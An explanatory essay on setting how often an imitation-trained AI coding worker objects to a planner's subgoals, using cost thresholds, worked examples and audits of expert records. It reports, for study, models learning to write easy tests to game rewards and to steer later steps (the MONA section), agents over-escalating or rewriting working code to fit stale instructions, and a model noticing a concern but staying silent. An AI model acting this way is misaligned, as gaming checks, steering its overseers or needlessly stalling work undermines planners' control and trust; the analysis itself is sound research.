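# Setting how often an imitation-trained AI worker objects to its instructions

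## What an imitation-trained worker learns about objecting

Developers train some AI systems to do a job by having them imitate records of experts at work, then give them short tasks of the same kind. Experts occasionally object that a task is a mistake, and a model that imitates them learns to object about as often as they did. That frequency reflects how often the experts' own colleagues made bad requests, so it may be much too high or much too low in another workplace.

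The planner is a person who divides a project into subgoals, each a single bounded task, and assigns them to the worker. The worker is the AI system that carries them out.

Suppose a planner is cleaning up a customer database and assigns a coding worker the subgoal of deleting a column of old price tiers. The worker searches the code and finds that the billing service, which another team runs, still reads that column every night. Deleting it would probably crash the next billing run. Software teams take this kind of risk seriously. GitLab's developer guide, *Avoiding downtime in migrations*, spreads the removal of one column over three releases, because running processes still expect the column and a deletion is hard to roll back. Developers first make the application ignore the column, then drop it, then remove the ignore rule. A good engineer in the worker's position would raise the problem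 before deleting the column.

### Objections, questions and refusals

A worker objects when it says that the planner should change or drop a subgoal and gives a reason, such as "The billing service still reads this column, so the deletion should wait." It asks a clarifying question when it needs missing information, such as which of two similarly named columns the planner means. It refuses when it declines the task. A worker that objects can still delete the column if the planner hears the reason and insists, so an objection leaves the planner with much more control than a refusal does.

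Anthropic draws similar lines in the constitution for its Claude models. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should still try to fix it the user's way. Claude should ask for clarification when an instruction is genuinely ambiguous. It should refuse only requests it thinks are wrong, and when it refuses, it should act as a "conscientious objector" who admits to not helping.

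Replies in real transcripts can be harder to classify. Some are simple, such as one in *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' sessions with coding agents, where the agent pauses to ask which workflow the user wants. But *Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often do several things in one reply. Jiang and colleagues repeatedly asked two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, to refactor code (restructure it without changing what it does) that was already clean. The agent left the code alone in 454 of 3,000 turns. In 83% of those turns it explicitly refused, in 61% it asked the user for a concrete goal, and in 47% it claimed that the code was already as good as it should be. Only the last of these gives a reason to drop the task, so only it counts as an objection in the sense used here. Anyone counting objections therefore needs a rule for mixed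 replies. They also need to be careful with keyword searches, because the study's first keyword detector had a precision of 34%, meaning that about two in three of the turns it flagged were false alarms.

Whether an objection was right depends on the subgoal. A flawed subgoal is one that a competent judge, knowing what the worker knew at the time, would want the planner to change before the worker carries it out. Any other subgoal is sound. The clause about the worker's knowledge does real work. If the billing code sits in a repository that the worker has no access to, the deletion counts as a sound subgoal for that worker, even though billing will still break. (A worker that never looks at anything would get off lightly under this wording, so files it had open to it should probably count as known.)

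Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a good borderline example in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*. Checkout keeps timing out, and a user asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. In the request logs, the timed-out payments had usually gone through and only the response was lost, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. For a worker that has read those logs, the subgoal is flawed as written, even though it sounds sensible without them.

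### What the training copies

Imitation training is supervised training on records of what human experts did. Each record pairs a situation with the expert's response. The situation is whatever the record preserves of what the expert saw, such as the request, the code, and perhaps some earlier messages. For each record, the model assigns a probability to each possible response, and training adjusts the model to make the expert's response more probable.

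It helps to work through a simplified case with only two responses, objecting and complying. Say that 50 records look alike to the model, and that the experts objected in 15 of them. If the model gives objecting the probability p, the quantity that training tries to maximise (the log-likelihood) is

15 log p + 35 log(1 − p).

The score is highest where 15/p = 35/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.3. In general, if experts objected k times in n similar situations, the best-scoring probability is k/n. The model therefore learns how likely such an expert is to object in that kind of situation.

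That expression has no term for the correctness of the 15 objections, so p is 0.3 whether all of them caught real flaws or none did.

The worker learns some of the experts' judgment, as long as the records show what the experts were reacting to. If the recorded code includes the billing service's query, and experts objected when they saw such queries and complied when they didn't, the worker can learn to do the same. But experts also know things that the records leave out. An engineer might have objected to deleting a column because someone from billing had mentioned at lunch that their service reads it. The record then contains only the request and the objection. From many such records, the worker learns how often requests to delete columns draw objections, and it will object about that often, whether or not another service reads the column.

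Automated code review shows what happens when a model learns to copy human comments without regard to their quality. It is only a related case, because reviewers comment on finished code rather than on a planner's subgoals. In *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation*, Lin, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2024) point out that earlier models gave every human comment equal weight in training. One reviewer in their examples noticed that a missing value would crash the program. Another thought a dot would look better than a semicolon, and a third was "a little confused" about two names. A model trained this way learns to imitate all three equally. Lin and colleagues note that experienced reviewers are more likely to find serious faults, but equal weighting gives the model no way to favour their comments.

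### One objection rate, two very different workers

Four quantities describe how a worker objects. The objection rate is the share of all assigned subgoals to which it objects. The hit rate is the share of flawed subgoals to which it objects, and the needless-objection rate is the same share for sound subgoals. The base rate of flaws is the share of assigned subgoals that are flawed in a given setting. They fit together like this:

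**objection rate = (base rate of flaws × hit rate) + ((1 − base rate of flaws) × needless-objection rate)**

Suppose 20 of every 100 subgoals are flawed, and a discerning worker has a hit rate of 80% and a needless-objection rate of 5%. It objects to 16 of the 20 flawed subgoals and 4 of the 80 sound ones, so its objection rate is 20%.

A second worker objects to one subgoal in five, regardless of content. Its hit rate and needless-objection rate are both 20%. It objects to 4 of the flawed subgoals and 16 of the sound ones, so its overall objection rate is also 20%. A planner who only counts objections can't tell the two workers apart, even though the second lets through 16 flawed subgoals and the first lets through 4.

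If both workers move to a new setting where only 5 subgoals in 100 are flawed, the discerning worker's objection rate falls to 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 8.75%, without retraining. The indiscriminate worker still objects to 20%. The worry about a copied frequency is therefore most serious where the records don't show the experts' reasons. But even the discerning worker becomes less useful after the move, because slightly more than half of its objections are now needless, compared with one in five before. A hit rate and needless-objection rate that work well in one workflow can be irritating in another.

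### Too many objections and too few

If a worker has to wait for the planner after each objection, objecting too often stalls the work. In a project of 20 sound subgoals done in sequence, a needless-objection rate of 5% gives a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, chance of at least one needless stop, treating the subgoals as independent. At a rate of 20%, the chance is about 99%, with an average of four needless stops. After enough of these, the planner will probably start answering objections without reading them, including the good ones.

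Users already complain about something similar. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a taxonomy of the ways delegating to agents goes wrong, includes "over-escalation" as a category. Its example is a refactor of a small service where the agent had the files and straightforward instructions, and the user had explicitly allowed it to make edits. Anthropic's constitution lists checking in more than necessary on simple agentic tasks among the behaviours that make Claude "more annoying and less useful". These complaints are mostly about questions and requests for permission, but a needless objection interrupts the planner in the same way.

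A worker that under-objects behaves like a deferential junior employee who does as told and assumes that the person in charge has thought about it. There is more evidence of this fault, but it comes from commercial coding agents, which did not learn by imitation alone. It therefore shows what under-objection looks like in practice but is little help in estimating how often imitation training produces it.

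In Jiang and colleagues' study of coding agents, for example, most of the measurable improvement in the code came in the first of ten turns, so a sensible agent would have stopped soon after. Every model kept editing, and in some runs the agent rewrote up to 31 times the original amount of code before first stopping. The simulated user was deliberately unreasonable, asking for more refactoring each time without saying what or why, so ordinary sessions would presumably go better.

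Wrong instructions can do more damage than pointless ones. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), the project's instruction file conflicted with its code, and Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Claude Code never rewrote existing code in this experiment. Agents also differ when a user insists on something that the project's documentation contradicts. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash complied without mentioning the contradiction in all six cases, while Claude Code and Kimi K3 never complied without mentioning it. In *The Pushback Paradox* (2026), seven of the twelve models followed the user in both test situations, which made them easy to stop but also easy to exploit.

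Part of the problem is that agents fail to act on evidence they already have. Liu and colleagues audited 100 failed attempts at tasks with incomplete instructions and found that in 21 of them, the agent ran a check whose output showed the problem but never fixed it. Incomplete instructions are also common. In 100 real coding sessions, 56% of opening instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. This makes it hard to believe that planners' subgoals are nearly always fine, although the figure is not a base rate of flaws, since many omissions call for a question or some initiative rather than an objection.

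A missed flaw also tends to spread to later work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the last, and found that a request built on broken code failed about twice as often. The broken code came from the agents' own mistakes, but a planner's mistake would probably carry forward in much the same way.

### Why some designers leave results out of the training

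Some designers deliberately rule out the obvious remedy, which is to reward the worker for objections that turn out well. This would be an outcome reward, a training signal computed from how the work later turned out. Their concern is that an objection affects what the planner does next, so a worker rewarded when the project succeeds by some measure could learn to object in order to get easier subgoals. For example, it might learn to make reasonable-sounding objections to strict tests, because projects pass more often when planners drop those tests.

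*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) sets out the logic formally. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a model for its actions and trains it to pick the action that maximises the present reward plus the expected later ones, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where γ sets how much later rewards count. The model therefore has an incentive to control later situations. Myopic training gives the model credit only for its present step, which amounts to setting γ to zero, and the researchers prove that this removes the incentive to control later steps. They also tested this on a model that wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, and it scored well in training while its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The myopic version scored lower in training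 but higher on the held-back tests.

Farquhar and colleagues still use reinforcement learning, with an overseer who approves steps that look useful for the future. Imitation training achieves something similar more simply, because the score for an objection depends on whether the expert objected at that point and not on what the planner did afterwards. But results can affect the training signal again. When Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on how a frozen copy of the model finished the task, the model again learned to use its first step to manipulate the second. Anyone who adjusts an imitation-trained worker later has to watch for the same problem.

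Myopic training also doesn't guarantee that a worker won't try to steer the plan. Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo's 2020 argument that a model trained this way might still learn to optimise for something during a task. Imitation can produce the same problem in an even more ordinary way, because some human experts object in order to steer a project their way, and a model that copies experts copies that too.

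Leaving results out of training considerably limits what the worker can learn. The objection that saved the billing run and the one that wasted an afternoon count the same, so the worker never finds out which of its objections helped. It can't learn from its own record to catch flaws that the experts missed, or to drop an objection that never proved useful. Farquhar and colleagues accept some loss of performance in their own method, expect it to be able to outperform imitation, and still say it is probably unnecessary for current systems. So for a worker that deletes columns and fixes bugs today, excluding outcome rewards is mostly a precaution about more capable successors. Designers who take that precaution have to choose an objection rate themselves, based on how much harm a missed flaw and a needless objection each do in their workflow.

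## Choosing a target from the costs of both errors

The right objection rate depends on how often instructions are flawed, which nobody knows in advance, so a designer has no good basis for picking a rate directly, such as one objection for every ten subgoals. The time lost to a needless objection or a missed flaw is easier to estimate, because most planners have some idea how long it takes to deal with an objection and how long they spent cleaning up after their last bad instruction. From those two figures, a designer can work out how likely a flaw has to be before the worker should object.

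### The threshold rule

Suppose the worker has read a subgoal and the files around it, and estimates the probability of a flaw at p. If it carries out a sound subgoal, the planner loses nothing. If it objects to a sound one, the planner loses C_needless, which covers the time spent reading and answering the objection and any loss from the delay. If it carries out a flawed subgoal, the planner bears the full loss L, such as a crashed billing run and the hours it takes to repair. If it objects to a flawed one, the planner loses h, because it still has to read the objection and change the plan.

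The expected cost of objecting is then (1 − p) × C_needless + p × h, and the expected cost of carrying out the subgoal is p × L. Objecting is at least as cheap when

(1 − p) × C_needless ≤ p × (L − h).

The difference L − h is C_missed, the loss from carrying out a flawed subgoal, net of the cost of objecting. Using the full loss would overstate what an objection saves, since the planner has to spend some time on the flaw either way. Rearranging gives the rule:

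**object when p ≥ C_needless / (C_needless + C_missed)**

The right-hand side is the objection threshold. If a needless objection wastes half an hour and a missed flaw wastes 10 hours, the threshold is 0.5/10.5, or about 5%. If a missed flaw wastes only 2 hours, the threshold is 20%.

This is a standard result in decision theory. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, apply it to AI code reviewers. If both errors cost the same, the reviewer should reject a patch once its chance of failing reaches 50%. If accepting a bad patch costs ten times as much as rejecting a good one, it should reject at about 9%. (They also found that stating the costs in the prompt can distort the model's probability estimates.)

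*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) gives a simpler-looking rule for delegated work, which is to escalate to a human when the chance of error exceeds the labour cost of escalating divided by the cost of an error. The two rules agree because, in the paper's model, the human spends the same time on every escalation. This makes h equal to C_needless, so the denominator reduces to L and the threshold becomes C_needless / L.

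The base rate of flaws doesn't appear in the formula because it already affects p. A strange request to delete a column is less likely to be a mistake if the planner rarely makes mistakes, so a worker that knows this should assign it a lower p.

The worker behaves as if it had a threshold even if nobody sets one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked eight language models to predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan, and then to act on the prediction or escalate. They told the models how accurate each prediction was likely to be. GPT-5-mini escalated about half the time when the accuracy was 53%, and the smaller GPT-5-nano did so when it was 91%. By the researchers' formula, GPT-5-mini acted as if an error cost about twice as much as an escalation, and GPT-5-nano as if it cost about 11 times as much. Neither ratio came from the costs of a real workplace. An imitation-trained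 worker presumably gets its threshold from the experts it imitates, and so from the costs in their workplace.

### Two workers and 20 subgoals

Two workers are each given a workflow of 20 subgoals, one of which is flawed. Worker A has a hit rate of 80% and a needless-objection rate of 10%. Worker B has a hit rate of 60% and a needless-objection rate of 2%. On average, A makes 0.8 needed objections and 0.10 × 19 = 1.9 needless ones, while B makes 0.6 needed objections and 0.02 × 19 = 0.38 needless ones.

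| Per workflow | Worker A | Worker B |
|---|---|---|
| Objections | 2.7 | about 1 |
| Share of objections that are needed | about 30% | about 61% |
| Chance of no needless objection | about 14% | about 68% |
| Cost if a missed flaw costs 10 hours | 2.95 hours | 4.19 hours |
| Cost if a missed flaw costs 2 hours | 1.35 hours | 0.99 hours |

The third row is 0.90¹⁹ for A and 0.98¹⁹ for B. A planner who wants to assign the work and come back when it's done would see A as a nuisance, because it needlessly interrupts six workflows in seven and most of its objections are wrong.

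A is still the better worker if flaws are expensive. At half an hour each, its needless objections cost 0.95 hours per workflow, and it misses the flaw one time in five, which costs another 2 hours on average if a missed flaw costs 10. B's needless objections cost only 0.19 hours, but it misses the flaw two times in five, which costs 4 hours. When a missed flaw costs only 2 hours, B comes out ahead. (These totals leave out h, which is the same for both workers.)

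The two workers lose the same amount of time overall when a missed flaw wastes 3.8 hours. A catches 0.2 more flaws per workflow than B but makes 1.52 more needless objections, or 7.6 for each extra flaw caught. At half an hour each, those 7.6 objections take 3.8 hours.

The threshold rule leads to the same conclusion. A and B could be the same model with two different thresholds. Lowering the threshold from B's to A's adds 1.72 objections per workflow, about 12% of which are needed. The added objections are worth making if the right threshold is 5%, but not if it is 20%.

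Planners who can't put a number on the harm of a missed flaw may find the break-even easier to judge. They only have to decide whether they would sit through seven or eight needless objections to avoid one missed flaw. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach when it is unknown how much users value their attention, calculating the value at which two ways of asking clarifying questions are equally good. Its results suggest that many questions add fairly little. Limiting customer-service agents to between one and three questions per task reduced the demand on users' attention by 36–73%, and the agents kept 86–94% of the task reward they earned without a limit. A similar cap on objections would be riskier, because it would silence the worker in projects where the planner has made many mistakes.

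The share of subgoals that are flawed matters as much as the time each error takes. If five of the 20 subgoals were flawed, A would lose less time than B even at 2 hours per missed flaw, with a total of 2.75 hours against B's 4.15. One flaw in 20 may well be too low an estimate, given how many opening instructions Liu and colleagues found to be incomplete. Whether A's objection rate of 13.5% or B's of 4.9% is better therefore depends on the workflow.

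At the extremes, a worker that never objected would lose 10 hours per workflow at the higher figure, and one that objected to every subgoal would lose 9.5. *Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026) reports a similar pattern when one AI agent decides when to cut off another's message, with a U-shaped cost curve as the threshold for interrupting varies.

Most of the reduction in losses from errors comes from the worker's ability to tell flawed subgoals from sound ones, which setting a threshold can't supply. In Kudum and colleagues' test, half of the patches were bad, and when accepting a bad patch was counted as ten times as bad as rejecting a good one, their system rejected every patch. That was no better than rejecting them all without review. If a worker following the formula would object to nearly everything, the designer should improve its judgment or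 give it more information before deploying it.

### Stopping work or noting a concern

The half hour in the example is for a blocking objection, where the worker stops until the planner replies. The harm from such an objection depends heavily on how quickly the planner answers. If a reply takes four hours, A's needless objections delay the average workflow by 7.6 hours and B's by about 1.5. The delay matters less if the worker can work on other subgoals in the meantime.

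With a non-blocking objection, the worker notes its concern and carries on. A needless objection takes the planner a few minutes to read. But if the subgoal is flawed, the planner finds out only after the worker has done it.

Suppose a note takes five minutes to read, and undoing a flawed subgoal afterwards takes 2 hours. A blocking objection still costs half an hour, whether or not the subgoal is flawed, and a flaw that the worker never mentions costs 10.5 hours in total, or 10 net. The expected costs in hours are:

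| What the worker does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Carries on silently | 10.5p |
| Notes the concern and carries on | 0.083 + 2p |
| Stops and waits | 0.5 |

Carrying on silently has the lowest expected loss when p is below about 1%, noting the concern does from there to about 21%, and stopping does above that. When stopping was the only way to object, the threshold for stopping was about 5%. Being able to note a concern without stopping therefore lets the worker raise more doubts and stop less often. In practice, the threshold for noting a concern should probably be well above 1%, because a planner who finds a note on nearly every subgoal will start skipping the notes.

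Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *Bellman Language Models*, work out a similar three-way choice for failed software tests at Mozilla. A failure can be a regression, meaning that a code change broke something, or an intermittent failure unrelated to the change. Dismissing a regression wastes two developer-hours, and withdrawing a harmless change wastes one. Escalating to a person takes 15 minutes either way. The best choice is to dismiss the failure when the chance of a regression is below 12.5% (0.25/2), withdraw the change when it is above 75% (1 − 0.25/1), and escalate in between. In practice, the system that used these figures did only about as well as a fixed rule of rerunning the test once and then escalating.

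Current models favour different forms of pushback. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, gave six models 100 requests for everyday advice, each with an instruction to leave ethics out of the answer. In one, someone who had missed an important deadline at work asked for a purely practical plan for protecting themselves. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the advice while openly challenging the instruction on 17 requests, and withheld the advice on 8. GPT-5 gave the advice while challenging the instruction on 5, and withheld the advice on 16. The other four models never challenged the instruction while giving the advice, and withheld the advice once in total.

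These weren't work tasks, and the models were objecting on moral grounds rather than pointing out a mistake in a plan, so we can't infer much from the rates about how often a coding worker would object. Still, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5 pushed back about equally often, on 25 and 21 items, but GPT-5 would have left a user who needed an answer without one twice as often, a difference that a designer looking only at the totals would miss.

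Some models also notice a concern but don't mention it. DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning Jalal-Kamali could read, brought up the ethical issue in its reasoning on 83 of the 100 items and set it aside every time without objecting. If a worker did the same with a flawed subgoal, the planner would be no better off than if the worker had noticed nothing.

The wording of an objection also affects how much time and effort it takes to handle. Zhang and colleagues scored agents' questions on how hard they were to read and how avoidable they were. A question counted as avoidable if the user had already answered it or the agent could look up the answer. Human annotators compared conversations that contained the same number of questions, and when they thought one took more effort than the other, their choice matched the score 75% of the time. An objection that names the file and proposes a change could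 take much less than half an hour to handle, which would justify a lower threshold for objecting.

### When to object

An objection can prevent only losses that haven't happened yet. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured a closely related effect for clarifications. They removed a necessary piece of information from each task, let an agent start work, and supplied the information at a set point between 10% and 90% of the way through. The agents couldn't ask for it, so the experiment measures how much the information helps at each point, not how well agents time their questions.

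The results depended on the kind of work. In short tasks using software tools, agents that learned the missing goal at the 10% mark succeeded at least once in three attempts in 78% of cases. This fell to 50% when they learned it at the 30% mark and 39% at the 70% mark, about the same as the 40% for agents that never learned it. In code repair, the success rate was 86% when agents got the answer early, 71% when they got it at the 90% mark, and 46% when they never got it. According to the paper's abstract, any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but the code-repair results contradict this. Each of these figures is based on a small sample of only about 20 combinations of task and model.

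Gulati and colleagues explain the decline with a simple bound. If C(t) is the share of the actions up to time t that depended on the missing information, then

value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t)),

because the agent can't take back what it has already done. If 60% of its actions so far relied on a wrong guess, at most 40% of the original value is left. Code edits are usually easy to reverse, which may be why late answers helped so much more in code repair.

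Irreversible steps therefore need a lower threshold for objecting. In the earlier example of deleting a database column, the planner might split the job into two subgoals, writing the deletion script and running it. Writing an unwanted script wastes perhaps an hour, so the threshold for objecting to the first subgoal is 0.5/1.5, or 33%. Running the script puts 10 hours at risk, so the threshold drops to 5%. If there is a 15% chance that another service still needs the column, the worker should object to running the script but not to writing it. A non-blocking note wouldn't help with the second subgoal, because the planner would read it after the column had been deleted.

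If one subgoal covers both steps, the worker has to decide how long to wait before objecting. Waiting makes sense if it expects to learn more as it works, for example by searching the code for other services that read the column. That search might settle the question and save the planner an interruption. If the worker expects to learn nothing more, it should object at once, because stopping later would waste more work.

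The harm each error does also changes over the life of a project. A flaw in an early subgoal can spoil everything that later subgoals build on it, as Cuadron and Gupta's chains of coding requests suggest, so early subgoals generally call for a lower threshold for objecting. In *PRISM*, a study of assistants that offer help unprompted, Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out that a missed chance to help does more harm near a deadline, and that an unwanted offer does less harm when the user is visibly stuck. Their method treats both harms as fixed because an assistant usually can't tell how much longer a session will last.

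### Rough costs, clustered errors and unread objections

The time losses in these calculations are guesses, and some wrong guesses do more harm than others. In the 20-subgoal example, a designer who expects a missed flaw to take up 2 hours will choose B. If it actually takes up 10, this choice wastes 1.24 hours per workflow. Choosing A when a missed flaw takes up 2 hours wastes only 0.36 hours. With these numbers, a designer who is unsure should lean towards the worker that objects more.

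There is some evidence that moderately misjudging the costs does little harm. *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems* (2026) tests rules for deciding when to call a language model on a stream of data. Random variation of about 30% in the price of a call raised total costs by less than 5%, while much larger variation raised them by 15–20%. But the price varied randomly from step to step, so some of the errors would have cancelled out. They would not cancel out for a planner who always underestimates the damage from bad instructions.

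The probability estimates can be rough too, as long as they fall on the same side of the threshold as the true probability. In the Mozilla example, Vatsa and Eiers note that estimating the chance of a regression at 30% when it is actually 50% doesn't change the decision, because escalating is best in both cases. Estimating it at 80% when it is actually 70% leads to the wrong choice.

Estimates that are consistently too high or too low are a bigger problem. The rule assumes calibrated probabilities, meaning that about one in five subgoals given a 20% chance of a flaw is flawed. When Fu and colleagues tried a cost-based threshold on an uncalibrated model, it did much worse than a fixed threshold of 50%. It caught 39% of the moments when users wanted help, compared with 92% for the fixed threshold, and a larger share of its offers were unwanted. The probabilities therefore need to be checked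 before the rule can be expected to improve on a fixed threshold.

Treating errors as independent is another simplification. A planner who misunderstands how billing works will probably write several flawed subgoals, and a worker that misses one is likely to miss the others. A worker that misreads a naming convention may raise the same needless objection five times in a row. Clustering doesn't change the average number of errors, so the expected costs in the table still hold if each error costs the same. But if A's needless objections cluster, more than 14% of its workflows will be uninterrupted by them, and some will have a great many.

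The assumption most likely to fail is that the planner reads every objection and acts on the correct ones. *Value of Information* (2026) has agents ask a question only when the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the burden of asking, and an objection has no benefit if the planner ignores it. About 70% of A's objections are needless, so its planner has good reason to start skimming them. If a missed flaw means 10 hours of lost work and B's planner heeds every correct objection, A's advantage disappears once its planner ignores more than about 15% of A's correct objections. If A's planner ignores 50% of them, A loses 6.95 hours per workflow, compared with 4.19 for B.

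Planners lose patience at different rates, but the effect always favours a somewhat higher threshold than the formula gives. It is also a reason to treat the most serious warnings separately. Fu and colleagues recommend hard rules to stop a cost calculation from suppressing critical security warnings, and a similar exemption could reasonably cover a worker's warning that it is about to delete data another team uses.

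## Finding the objection rate in the human records

The threshold is the target for the worker's behavior, but an imitation-trained worker starts from its experts' habits. The designer therefore also needs to know those experts' hit rate and needless-objection rate, and the base rate of flaws in the requests they received. Finding these rates requires an audit of the records the worker will learn from. Published figures can't replace the audit, because they vary widely between workplaces and often measure something other than objections, but they show where an audit can go wrong.

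### How to audit the records

The audit starts with a list of every occasion on which an expert received a request and could have objected. Counting only the objections isn't enough, because an expert who objects to 40 of 50 requests is very different from one who objects to 40 of 5,000. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) shows how much the denominator matters. Berman sat in the jumpseat on 60 ordinary airline flights and noted every departure from procedure he could see, an average of 15 per flight. But at one airline the checklists alone had 197 items, and pilots could deviate on each item in several ways, so the researchers estimated that checklist errors occurred in probably well under 1% of the opportunities.

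Auditors need a rule for hints as well as one for mixed replies. In *Facing hierarchy*, Garber, Posner and colleagues (2022) put eight trainee obstetricians in a simulated birth where the baby's heart trace showed the need for an urgent caesarean and the supervisor did nothing. In interviews afterwards, some trainees described simply reporting the trace and feeling they had done their duty. Others tried to hint, presenting the facts so that the supervisor would reach the right decision unaided, and others were ready to argue openly for the operation. Arguing openly is clearly an objection and simply reporting the trace is not, but whether a hint counts is a judgment call that the auditors should settle before they start counting.

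Next, judges label a sample of requests as flawed or sound. They should see only what the expert could see at the time. They should not see the expert's reply, because knowing that somebody objected makes a request look more suspicious. Two judges should label each request separately, since competent people often disagree about whether a request is flawed.

Merge outcomes are a poor substitute for judges' decisions about whether an objection was needed. *Which Pull Requests Get Accepted and Why?* (Dey and Mockus, 2020) studied 483,988 proposed changes to popular JavaScript packages and defined the quality of a change as its probability of being merged. This definition suited the paper's goal of helping maintainers sort their queues, but it would mislead an audit. If a reviewer points out a flaw, the author fixes it and the maintainer merges the result, the outcome label makes a correct objection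 look needless. Sound changes also fail for unrelated reasons. *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues, 2021) found that developers abandoned some contested patches because of release planning, or because someone else was already solving the same problem.

Suppose a team's records contain 2,000 requests and the experts objected to 100 of them. The judges label all 100 and find 70 flawed. They also label a random 200 of the 1,900 requests that drew no objection and find 10 flawed. That 5% rate suggests that the experts missed about 95 flawed requests in total.

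| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert objected | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Expert complied (estimated) | 95 | 1,805 | 1,900 |
| Total | 165 | 1,835 | 2,000 |

The base rate of flaws is 165/2,000, or about 8%. The hit rate is 70/165, or 42%, and the needless-objection rate is 30/1,835, or 1.6%.

The hit rate is by far the least certain of these figures. Ten flawed cases in a sample of 200 silent cases are consistent with a true share of about 3% to 9%, which puts the hit rate between 29% and 58%. If the judges labelled 800 silent cases and again found 5% flawed, the range would narrow to between 36% and 50%. Judges who read only the objections would learn that 70% of them were justified, but nothing about the flaws that the experts did not object to. Most of the labelling should therefore go into the cases where nobody objected, although this is tedious because nearly all of them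 will be fine.

The audit should cover each team or client separately. If one team objects to 2% of requests and another to 30%, a worker that can't tell whose records it is learning from will object at a rate somewhere in between, which matches neither team.

### Rates in medicine, aviation and open-source review

Existing studies fill in only parts of such a table. The cockpit observations come closest to a hit rate, and they record behaviour rather than what people say they would do. Crews caught and corrected, or at least discussed, only 18% of the 899 deviations that Berman saw. The share was 35% for deviations in primary procedures, such as configuring the aircraft's systems, 14% for those in checklist use and 6% for those in monitoring. The extremes were 25 of 33 failures to coordinate with air traffic control and one of 113 omitted verifications. An average hit rate can therefore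 hide categories of flaw that the experts almost never mention, and a worker that imitates them will probably pass over the same ones.

These figures aren't pure hit rates, because some deviations were trivial, others were sensible choices under a heavy workload, and a pilot who silently fixes a colleague's mistake has caught it but hasn't objected. The figures also depend on how they were measured. Dismukes and Berman cite an earlier programme of airline observations in which crews caught 36% of errors, and a flight-simulator study in which they detected and managed 63%. They suggest that their own figure is lower partly because they recorded very minor deviations and partly because simulators don't fully capture the pressures of a real flight.

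Figures from hospitals are usually higher, but most come from asking people what they would do. *Silence That Can Be Dangerous* (Schwappach and Gehring, 2014) surveyed 1,013 Swiss oncology staff, mostly nurses, using four short written scenarios in which a colleague made an error or broke a safety rule. Each scenario had eight versions, which varied details such as who made the error and whether the patient was watching. Respondents rated how likely they were to speak up from 1 to 7, and anything above 4 counted as a yes. Depending on the version, 74–96% said they would speak up about a supervisor's failure to check a prescription, 82–94% about a rule broken while preparing medication, 59–92% about one broken during a lumbar puncture, and 45–81% about a missed hand disinfection.

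Every scenario contained a lapse, so these numbers resemble people's predictions of their own hit rates. They don't measure needless objections. A survey that also included scenarios where the colleague had done nothing wrong could have measured both.

Trainee doctors are more guarded. *Conflict in intensive care units* (Jabaley, Brummell and colleagues, 2026), a review of earlier research, reports that 71% of trainees were willing to raise a safety threat with an attending (a senior supervising doctor), but only 20% were willing to raise unprofessional behaviour. In *Motivators and barriers to engagement with evidence-based practice*, Hong, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2019) asked British and Irish trainees whether they would feel comfortable querying a colleague's management plan because of research they had read. Among the doctors, 57.7% said yes without conditions, 19.6% said only if the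 colleague was more junior or less experienced, 15.5% said it depended on the situation, and 7.1% said no.

Querying a plan is closer to what a worker does than pointing out unwashed hands. But doctors who feel comfortable objecting may still not do it, and the question didn't specify how often plans needed querying. The sample was also small and unusual, with 188 doctors, nearly a third of them in public health.

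The oncology staff averaged 81% and the pilots 18%, but they were different professions dealing with different errors, so the figures don't show that people say they will speak up four times as often as they do. To measure that gap, researchers would have to survey people and then watch the same people at work. Some evidence does suggest that colleagues expect too much. Taylor, Columbus and colleagues (2024), in *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm*, ran 13 simulated obstetric emergencies in which the lead obstetrician secretly followed a script containing five lapses, such as asking for a drug the patient shouldn't have. The obstetricians expected the team to challenge such obvious errors directly, and were surprised and unsettled that it hardly ever did. If a designer asks a manager how often the staff object, the answer will probably be too high.

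In open-source software, objections are at least written down. Hirao and colleagues analysed 49,694 reviews from OpenStack and Qt, two large projects in which reviewers give each patch a positive or negative score. Between 15% and 37% of the patch revisions they studied received both positive and negative scores. This range can't serve as an objection rate because it leaves out patches that every reviewer disliked, but it does show that whether the record contains an objection can depend on who reviews the patch. In one Qt review, a reviewer gave a patch the highest score and another then blocked it, arguing that it should have a wider scope. They discussed it for five days without agreeing. A month later the author abandoned the patch, and never submitted another to that part of the project.

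### What the records leave out

An expert who notices a problem and stays silent leaves the same record as one who saw nothing wrong. Berman and Dismukes (2010), in *Designing a Better Error Trap*, report that even from the cockpit jumpseat they couldn't tell whether a pilot had missed a colleague's deviation or had noticed it and said nothing. Someone reading a ticket history years later has much less information than they had.

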